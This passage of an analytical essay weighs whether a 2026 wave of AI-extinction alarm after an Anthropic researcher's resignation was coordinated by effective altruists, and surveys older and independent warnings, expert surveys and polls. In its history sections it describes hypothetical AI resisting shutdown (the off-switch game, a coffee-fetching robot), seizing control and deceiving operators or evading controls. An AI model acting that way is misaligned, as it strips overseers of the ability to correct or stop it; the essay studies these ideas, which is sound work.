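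The Review found that three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts how AI might develop. Coxon's account had no followers, so the thread is unlikely to have reached them by chance. They could have looked for it after reading the Journal's article, but more likely someone had told them to expect it.

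Coxon's own account supports this. He told friends and members of the AI safety community that he wanted advice only after deciding on his own to leave, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Those people quickly amplified what he wrote. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in group chats, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word. Lambert calls it "an opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political campaign. His guess about the group chats fits the reposts well.

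Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, which made the publicity look even better organised. Someone advising Coxon might have known the podcast's release date and chosen the same day. But Coxon had joined Anthropic only that summer and left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had a strong financial reason to choose a later date.

The Review also finds it suspicious that his account was less than a week old and had never posted. The Algorithmic Bridge describes the thread as his first tweet and says he had not spoken publicly about his fears before. A person with no account has to open one to make an announcement, so the new account shows only that he was preparing some days ahead. If anything, it counts slightly against a long campaign, because publicists with two months to prepare would probably have given him a few followers and some earlier posts.

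Pirate Wires found better evidence in late September. It reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working on Coxon's media appearances, according to a summary in Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. But Coxon answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

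That answer is hard to reconcile with the email or with his statement that he had sought advice from the AI safety community. He may have understood Baier to be asking whether someone else was behind the resignation. Neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires, so the contradiction remains unresolved. But the interview date was the day after he resigned, and by then much of the American press wanted to talk to him. The report does not establish whether the firm began work before the thread or was brought in to handle the response.

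The firm's client list is also weak evidence of allegiance, since the firm has worked for both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, a critic of effective altruism.

### Coxon's past

Goertzel mainly complains that the press presented Coxon as a programmer who became frightened of his own work, when he had been close to these communities before he trained any models. The evidence for the connection is good. Coxon read *Superintelligence* at school. After Cambridge he joined a circle of rationalists who wanted to reform the British government, and lived at Newspeak House in London, which calls itself an independent residential college and brings together people interested in technology and politics. He said on X that he relates to the rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

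The financial link is weaker. Goertzel reports that Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He took the figure from a think tank's reading of the foundation's filings, and calls it "online gossip at this point" because the records no longer seem to be public. Even if the figure is right, a grant is weak evidence for Goertzel's assumption that Coxon considered himself an effective altruist.

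Goertzel then concludes that Coxon took the jobs to change the companies from within, because 80,000 Hours has advised people to do this. Little of what is known about Coxon's career supports this. He chose pretraining, which makes models more capable, and refused to leave it when a friend who thought the work dangerous tried to persuade him. A former colleague at OpenAI remembers him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. These are recollections from friends and colleagues, and someone who wanted to change a company might keep quiet until he had influence. But Coxon apparently left Anthropic within months, before he could have gained much influence.

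Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Goertzel's correction is still useful, because Coxon came across Bostrom's argument as a teenager, and a reader who thought he had discovered the danger by himself would give his fear too much weight. But Coxon also claimed that people building AI privately fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that factual claim doesn't depend on his reading.

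Some of Coxon's colleagues confirmed this. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, backed Coxon's account, and Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic for METR, called it "broadly accurate". The Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon told PBS, in a transcript carried by TPT, that others at the company could have distanced themselves from him but did the opposite.

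All three did safety research, Hubinger has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and Benton had been on Coxon's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because they were not a random sample, their views are good evidence of what safety researchers think but weaker evidence of what thousands of other employees think.

### Answers to the charge of marketing

Another suspicion is that the alarm serves the AI companies. People who believe a product could take over the world may also believe it is worth a lot of money. Coxon denied in the thread that it was a marketing stunt, and told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up shares is fairly strong evidence that he was not trying to raise their price. But he might still have an interest in OpenAI, where he spent most of his career, and a committed activist might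 also give up money, so it doesn't rule out a campaign.

Anthropic's response fits the marketing theory badly. Coxon said publicly that the company was behaving irresponsibly, and Amodei answered that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. A chief executive trying to protect the company's valuation could have given a safer answer, although agreeing with a popular critic can also be good public relations.

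Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants a slowdown, argues that companies marketing themselves with fear would not discourage their employees from voicing it. He says current staff are mostly reluctant to speak, especially at Anthropic, and that the most worried people keep resigning so they can speak. The letter of 28 July weakens his argument, because more than a thousand current employees signed it under their own names with their chief executives' approval, though it was much milder than anything Coxon wrote.

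### The organisers and the investigators

The signatories asked the government to help develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace of automated AI development. The Review describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, but they did not ask it to do so. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The Decoder found from comments on the letter's website that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

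The letter openly acknowledged the "organizational support" of Guidelight and Encode. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also been discussing the need to slow down with White House officials. The Review leaves out OpenAI's contribution, although the campaign looks less like a plan by effective altruists if the company whose agents caused the crisis helped to write its main document.

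The Review supports its case with a long list of personal and financial links. They differ a great deal in strength.

| Link | How good it is as evidence of a tie to EA |
|---|---|
| Beth Barnes, who runs METR, founded an effective altruism society in Exeter | Strong: she organised for the movement |
| Ajeya Cotra, an author of the METR and Redwood report, co-founded a Berkeley EA group and worked at Coefficient Giving | Strong, for the same reason |
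| Hjalmar Wijk, another author, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute | Moderate: long contact, though he may have had his own views |
| Ryan Greenblatt, a third author, worked with 80,000 Hours | Moderate |
| Encode receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Moderate for its funding, weak for its staff's beliefs |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's fund | Strong for Longview, but the FTX money adds nothing |
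| Steven Adler of Guidelight worked for Jason Crawford's institute | Close to none |
| Lieu and Obernolte received donations from Anthropic | None for EA; some for Anthropic's interest in their votes |

Hedley joined Longview in 2024, and FTX's fund had closed in 2022. The money therefore arrived before he did.

Two of the Review's statements about people are wrong or misleading. It says that Jaan Tallinn founded and now leads both of Encode's funders. This is roughly fair for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, since he supplies most of its money. But he was only one of the Future of Life Institute's founders, and another, Max Tegmark, has long been its president and public face. The Review also calls Crawford an effective altruist. He is a leading writer in the progress movement, which celebrates technology and economic growth, and in 2021 he asked readers of the EA Forum where exactly his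 movement and theirs disagreed. The Review's link between Adler and effective altruism depends on Crawford, so this error leaves little support for it.

The people who investigated the attack do have these ties, which give readers a reason to want a second opinion. The Review also reports whom one of Redwood's founders used to date, which has no bearing on a technical report. But OpenAI decided what evidence the investigators could see, and Singal, who openly supports EA, thinks its limits were surprisingly severe. OpenAI also had the records and a strong motive to correct any exaggeration. If the report had a bias, it could have been towards leaving things out.

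### Why this resignation spread

The network of advocates that amplified Coxon already existed when earlier researchers quit. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in its first two days. Coxon's thread reached about 175 million, nearly thirty times Leike's total. Advocates had good reason to share the earlier posts too, so their help can't explain most of the difference. But neither Leike nor Sharma is known to have had a newspaper exclusive, so better publicity may explain some of it.

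In the meantime, opposition to new data centres had become a majority view around February and March 2026, partly because people feared higher electricity bills. The attack on Hugging Face followed, along with similar but smaller incidents at Anthropic and Meta, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions in its account of the resignation. By September many people who had never heard of effective altruism were ready to think badly of AI companies.

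Luck probably mattered as well. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it and repeat it to others, who do the same. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It can also depend on which accounts happen to share a post first. The reposts by Calvin and Kokotajlo may therefore have mattered more than their number suggests, even if neither man expected what followed. Coxon says the response surprised him, and Lambert thinks nobody foresaw it.

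Lawmakers do not seem to have been waiting for a signal either. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, told a reporter that he used to have to fight for their attention. After the resignation, about six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting he had arranged with one, and asked questions as basic as how much time was left. The book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky had already persuaded Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman. Advocates had spent years preparing politicians to take the subject seriously, which made a quick response possible that September without anyone having to plan it.

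### Was there a single plan?

Nobody planned the attack that started the sequence, and the Review itself calls it a "standalone cybersecurity incident" that effective altruists exploited. Any plan must therefore have begun after the attack. Planners would then have needed OpenAI, which released its own report alongside METR's, to cooperate, knowingly or not. They would also have needed the endorsement of Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic and who had opposed Hassabis's proposal for an industry standards body. It seems more likely that these people reacted to the same news, each with their own reasons for wanting rivals to slow down.

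OpenAI's later behaviour supports that view. In September it announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. A company might sign a letter to please its staff, but it is less likely to shelve a product for that reason, because doing so is expensive. The advocates on the Review's list also had no power to order OpenAI to withhold the model.

The Review's account also makes events seem more orderly than they were. Four weeks separated the letter from the METR report, and Coxon resigned two weeks later. AI companies, researchers and politicians made news nearly every week that summer, so a writer could have picked out several other sequences and presented each as planned. The Review picked events involving people with ties to EA, and so found ties to EA at every step.

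Effective altruists answer that the movement has nobody who could give such orders. AFP notes that Zachary Robinson's organisation supports the movement without directing it. That is true, but a dozen friends could run a publicity campaign without any official body knowing. Groups with links to EA do run campaigns. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a group called Irreplaceable launched on 28 August and offered organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and Irreplaceable's website names no donors. A sceptic called it astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. The job advertisements make it plain that the walkouts were planned, but no comparable evidence has emerged for the sequence that ended with Amodei's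 essay.

The Review's evidence does little to show whether there was a single plan. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a single plan is one-tenth as likely as ordinary cooperation combined with independent reactions, which is odds of 1 to 10. An exclusive interview and a few quick reposts are about equally likely in both cases, so the odds stay at 1 to 10. But if there were an email from early August that laid out the report, the resignation and the essay in order, and such an email were a thousand times as likely under a single plan, the odds would become 100 to 1 in favour of one.

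The evidence establishes that Coxon planned his announcement, that sympathetic advocates helped spread it, and that several of them have long-standing ties to EA or the rationalists. It also leaves serious doubt about his answer to Baier. DEY. could clear up much of this by saying when it started working with him and who, if anyone, paid.

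## Warnings about AI from outside these communities

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told radio listeners in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually be in charge. LessWrong opened in 2009, so neither rationalists nor effective altruists invented the fear of AI. The claim that AI safety advocacy began with them is about organised concern, though, and it could still be right if the scientists who give warnings today picked up their fears from these communities and did little to check them.

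### Four early texts

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so at some stage they would probably "take control". In another broadcast that year, he imagined keeping machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect of a takeover "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and thought it would come within a thousand years if it came at all. He took the idea from Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and did not explain why machines would want control.

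Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they need to be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. The danger Wiener described doesn't require a machine with greater general intelligence than people or desires of its own.

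I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing, coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He thought the first machine to outdo people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. Yudkowsky made the same reversal a few years later.

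Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000. He feared engineered organisms, molecular machines and intelligent robots, mainly because all three might copy themselves, which would let a single mistake spread without limit. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Three months after the article appeared, Yudkowsky founded an institute to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Joy had some connection to the transhumanists, since his alarm began with a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later helped start the Singularity Summit.

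By 1965 these writers had described machines that improve themselves, machines given a slightly wrong purpose, and people who cannot intervene in time. Much later, Omohundro and Bostrom added the argument that almost any goal would give a capable machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The idea that AI could be dangerous is therefore older than these communities, but none of the four earlier writers started a research field or a movement to deal with the danger.

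### Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote the textbook that much of the field learned AI from. The first edition, in 1995, already raised the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. The third edition, in 2009, cites Yudkowsky on how to design a friendly AI, so Russell knew of his work years before becoming a prominent critic of the field. In 2014 Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Huffington Post that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "might also be the last". Tegmark was helping to found the Future of Life Institute that year.

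Russell explained his reasoning in a short piece for the website Edge. A machine that optimises some quantities will often push the ones nobody mentioned to extremes. A machine told only to minimise a hospital's spending, for example, would close the wards. This is essentially the argument of Wiener, whom Russell often quotes. It does not depend on an intelligence explosion or on the value of future generations.

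He also proposed a remedy. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three Berkeley colleagues showed that a machine has a reason to let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. Take a robot that thinks there is a 60% chance that an action would benefit its owner by 10 points and a 40% chance that it would cost the owner 20. If the owner knows which is true and will stop a harmful action, the robot's choices are worth:

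- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2;
- switching itself off: 0;
- letting the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot does best by letting the owner control the switch. This advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain, even mistakenly, of what the owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner is a poor judge.

Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to help Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and gave more later. The first grant came two years after his public warning, so the funding cannot have caused the warning, but his earlier contact with the ideas may have influenced it.

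### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton had heard the argument that AI is dangerous long before he acted on it. A 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom by Raffi Khatchadourian describes Hinton and Bostrom talking at a meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level machines before 2070 and feared mainly that governments would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

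Eight years later, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risk. Lichtenberg notes that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away and was revising that estimate down. Bostrom's argument had not changed since 2015, but AI systems had, and part of Hinton's reason was technical. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share everything by combining their changes, whereas a person may need years to teach someone else a subject. He was also struck that language models contained far more knowledge than any living person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

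Hinton's estimates of the risk vary. Lichtenberg cites him as giving a 10% to 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and Alexander quotes a range of 10% to 50%. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His estimates show that he takes the danger seriously, but they are too rough to use in calculations.

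Alexander uses Hinton and Bengio to show that experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside. Bengio, an academic in Montreal, is a fair example, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, although he quit to speak out. Hinton is not known to have received money from an EA funder.

Bengio has closer ties to these communities. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $2.4 million to his institute, now called Mila, for research on AI risks, and he had also attended the Future of Life Institute's conferences. Yet he became publicly alarmed only in 2023, almost six years after the grant, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause following the release of ChatGPT. In a later TED talk he said researchers had expected such AI to take decades or centuries, and now it might take only a few years. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that started with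 money from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and others. His current work therefore depends partly on these funders, but he had become alarmed before they funded it.

Bengio worries most about AI that acts instead of just answering questions. LawZero is trying to build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. This resembles the "tool" that Karnofsky proposed in 2012 and Yudkowsky criticised, so Bengio agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger but not the remedy.

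Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. Mila and Britain's AI Security Institute supply its secretariat. Unlike a LessWrong post, the report has government backing. But Bengio oversaw it and has ultimate responsibility for it, so it is not an independent check on his judgement.

### Yann LeCun and other dissenters

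LeCun knows the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio do, and he thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. He doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They wrote that this desire evolved in some social animals and that engineers have no need to build it into machines.

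Russell answered LeCun online with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which would still have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards, and that they would correct mistakes as they went along. By then the two men disagreed mostly about whether engineers would get the safeguards right. Russell thought they might well fail to specify them, while LeCun expected them to succeed, as they have with other machines.

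LeCun's opinion deserves the same consideration as Amodei's fears, because both men held their views before their current companies existed. Critics might point out that LeCun worked for Meta and, according to Alexander, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Some dissenters have worked on safety themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Researchers can't test a prediction of extinction in advance, but they can test some of the claims it rests on, such as whether models deceive their operators or evade controls.

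Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, questions whether AI could cause extinction by making a lethal virus. He compares making one to building with Lego without instructions, because the sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, and one error ruins the result. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. This is a good reason to doubt that a clever design would be enough, but it is less reassuring about an AI system that could run many experiments or persuade skilled people to help. It also doesn't address cyberattacks and manipulation, which Hinton worries about too.

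### The one-sentence statement

In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs and Open Philanthropy has helped to fund, organised the statement. Several hundred people signed at first, including many professors. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names three company leaders among the signatories: Sam Altman, Daniela Amodei, and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. LeCun did not sign.

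The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign it. The organiser's ties help to explain why the statement appeared and why it mentioned extinction instead of, say, unemployment, but not why Hinton, who had just given up his job to talk about the danger, agreed with it. It is much harder to tell how much signatories who had never spoken about AI before had thought about the matter for themselves.

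### What AI researchers say when asked

Famous scientists may not be typical of their field. AI Impacts, the research group whose survey work FTX's fund supported, has asked ordinary researchers about the future of AI since 2016. For its fourth survey, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses for people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026. The group's previous survey had 2,778 respondents, although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the new one the largest conducted at the time.

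AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly gave some people a general version of the question, some a version that specified a loss of human control as the cause, and others a version that set a limit of 100 years. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. While 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety, they were evenly divided on the speed of development over the next five years, with 34% preferring it to be faster, 34% preferring it to be slower, and 29% liking the current pace.

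Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous survey for its links to effective altruism and its framing of the extinction question. The links do exist, since Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, started it with Paul Christiano in 2014, and MIRI was its parent organisation for years. These links could distort the results if worried researchers were more likely to answer, or if the question itself produced high numbers.

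AI Impacts has a fairly good defence against the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to answer its surveys. Grace explains in the group's *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". In 2022 she sent invitations with the logos of MIRI, Bostrom's institute, both or neither, and response rates hardly differed. The most useful check is the median among 2023 respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. It was 5%, the same as everyone else's, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot alone have produced that result.

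The response rate still leaves room for error. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as their colleagues, then the 51% in the sample would correspond to about

0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 2 × 0.49) ≈ 34%

of the researchers invited. That would be a minority, but a large one. A group that selects itself more strongly can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper by the organisers of an event at Harvard, reports that the audience gave an average of 50.5% beforehand to a question adapted from the survey, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023.

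The way the question was asked is a bigger problem. In a separate study, people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that a person who believed the chance was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. She is probably right that most respondents did not have a tiny probability in mind. But she admits that the forecasts are unreliable, and that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction and how much to people permanently losing power.

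The first survey offers some evidence that researchers were not just repeating Yudkowsky. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half of them gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct, and only 29% thought it was probably correct. Yet the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Many must have had some other reason for concern, or at least did not need Yudkowsky's central premise of an intelligence explosion.

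### Surveys by other teams

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London with no apparent connection to these communities surveyed researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,260 responses. When the team asked which one thing about AI worried people most, only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk, while 10.6% concerned malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. Including answers about alignment and control, and about people losing their agency, raises the figure for existential risk to 8.4% at most. Of all respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

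This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing they consider possible. A homeowner might put the chance of a serious fire at 5% and still worry more about the mortgage. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In both surveys, then, extinction is not what most researchers worry about most, which the 51% figure alone does not show.

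The London survey is no more representative. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3%. They also think the emphasis on speculative risks crowds out risks more worth studying, and they cite Ahmed's critical study of AI safety. The two teams have opposite sympathies, so their agreement is reassuring.

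Other surveys measure more broadly whether the field is worried at all. O'Donovan and colleagues describe one by Bao and others in which 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. In a Pew survey of 1,013 experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* jokes that people who work on AI "would say that, wouldn't they?" Researchers' careers do give them a reason to play down the danger, so it is more notable when they admit there is one.

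Two studies that seem to offer outside confirmation are not fully independent of these communities. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority, up from 47% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Some of its authors worked at a centre that was then part of Bostrom's institute. In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland report that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe without further safeguards. Members of that team have long written on the EA Forum. The experts also specialise in AI risk, and the definition of a catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

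The news site Cybernews came closer to an independent test in October 2026, when it asked 103 AI researchers whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. The sample is small, and a "major risk" may be much less severe than extinction. The simplest way to check AI Impacts' number would be to ask a similar sample the same question it asked, but none of these outside teams has done so.

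### The public

Many Americans are also worried about AI, though the share depends on how the question is worded. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Roughly three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer cites an Ipsos poll published in March in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

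These questions do not mention extinction. The pollster David Shor asked about it more directly after Coxon's resignation, and 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". In a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults a year earlier, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. It is easier to agree that AI could threaten humanity's survival than that it would destroy humanity, so the 11-point difference does not show that fear grew by that much.

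People who say yes also don't necessarily think about it much. In Mowshowitz's account of Shor's results, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had gained as much in one week as in the previous year. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo poll found them at least somewhat helpful.

### How independent are these warnings?

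People can reach an idea independently, borrow it and check it, or simply repeat it. Turing, Wiener and Good wrote before these communities existed, so they were not influenced by them. Their agreement with Yudkowsky is still not independent support for his argument, because he drew on Vinge, who drew on Good. Joy also wrote before LessWrong existed, but his sources overlapped with those of the transhumanists.

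Russell, Hinton and Bengio are best described as having borrowed the idea and checked it. All three had encountered the argument through people connected with these communities before they gave their best-known warnings. Each changed it or waited for evidence, which suggests that they checked it. Russell based his case on Wiener's problem and worked on a solution, Hinton was persuaded by what the models could do, and Bengio chose a remedy that Yudkowsky had criticised. LeCun rejected the same argument, so encountering it does not determine what an expert will think. But the three who worry know one another and read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be.

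The survey respondents are harder to classify as inside or outside these communities. Those who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines are the least likely to have answered out of loyalty to a cause, but because they had thought about the subject so little, their answers are also weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Many may have repeated something from the news. The researchers who had thought about it a great deal gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, but this group also includes most of those with ties to AI safety.

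Most of the public has no way to check the argument. Many may be copying a view that others seem to hold, as in the cascades that Lichtenberg describes. Politicians can therefore learn from the polls what voters fear, but not how dangerous AI is. The polls also don't show that voters got the fear from effective altruists. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, explained it to the Associated Press by recalling *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". That film came out in 1984, before Yudkowsky began writing about AI.

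## Whether the claim is a strawman

Critics who trace the fear of AI to effective altruists and rationalists can be right about the history and still misdescribe what these people believe. They can also describe the beliefs accurately but reject them for a bad reason. Defenders of the two communities accuse critics of both mistakes, but each accusation needs its own evidence.

### Strawman, genetic fallacy and ad hominem

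A strawman is a weaker or distorted version of an opponent's position that someone attacks in place of the real one. To prove that a claim is a strawman, a defender has to state the real position and show how the claim differs from it.

Judging a belief by its origin is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but other chemists could test the structure, and it held up. People who commit the genetic fallacy often also argue ad hominem, attacking the person making a claim instead of the claim, because the easiest way to discredit a belief's origin is to discredit the people who first held it.

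The origin claim and the ties claim are about who did what. They can be false or exaggerated, but they aren't strawmen, because neither describes what effective altruists believe. The dismissal claim by itself is a genetic fallacy. It also involves a strawman when critics support it by inaccurately describing what effective altruists believe.

The best-known defences of the movement do not use the terms "strawman" or "ad hominem". Singer complains that the White House memo dug up his most controversial statements on other subjects without showing that they had influenced effective altruism, and that it smeared other leading members in equally irrelevant ways. This is in effect a charge of ad hominem argument. The Economist's editorial says that critics find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball", and that calling the movement fanatical and cultish is "too crude". The second remark comes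 closer to a charge of strawmanning.

The word "strawman" does appear in *Alice Crary's bad criticisms of effective altruism*, an EA Forum post about a philosopher who has no part in the 2026 dispute. According to the post, Crary faulted effective altruists for supporting only projects that randomised trials can measure, and also for supporting longtermist projects that no such trial could measure. The first criticism is wrong because effective altruists do support those longtermist projects.

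Defenders who accused every critic of the genetic fallacy would themselves be attacking a strawman, but President Trump comes close to committing the fallacy. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he wrote that those who say AI will destroy the world "are the same people" who had said so about climate change. A record of false alarms would be a fair reason to trust someone less, but Trump named nobody, and Hinton, Bengio and Amodei did not become known for predicting climate disaster.

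The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave a better argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that people who fear AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of both communities. The remark about membership concerns origins. The habit is to start from a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. Readers can check the steps in such a chain, and if the steps are weak, the argument fails no matter who made it.

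### "The probability isn't zero"

DataRepublican, the commentator who mapped the EA network, argues that effective altruists do not need to explain how AI would kill everyone. "They only have to establish the probability isn't zero," DataRepublican wrote, because any chance of extinction outweighs everything else in their calculations. If so, arguing with them would be pointless, since nobody can prove that the probability is zero.

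This description has some basis. Bostrom's calculation makes a tiny reduction in risk worth more than most charities could achieve. The Economist worries about the same arithmetic. Singer says that some members rank the loss of all future generations far above any present concern, and that he has often spoken against the attention they gave to extinction.

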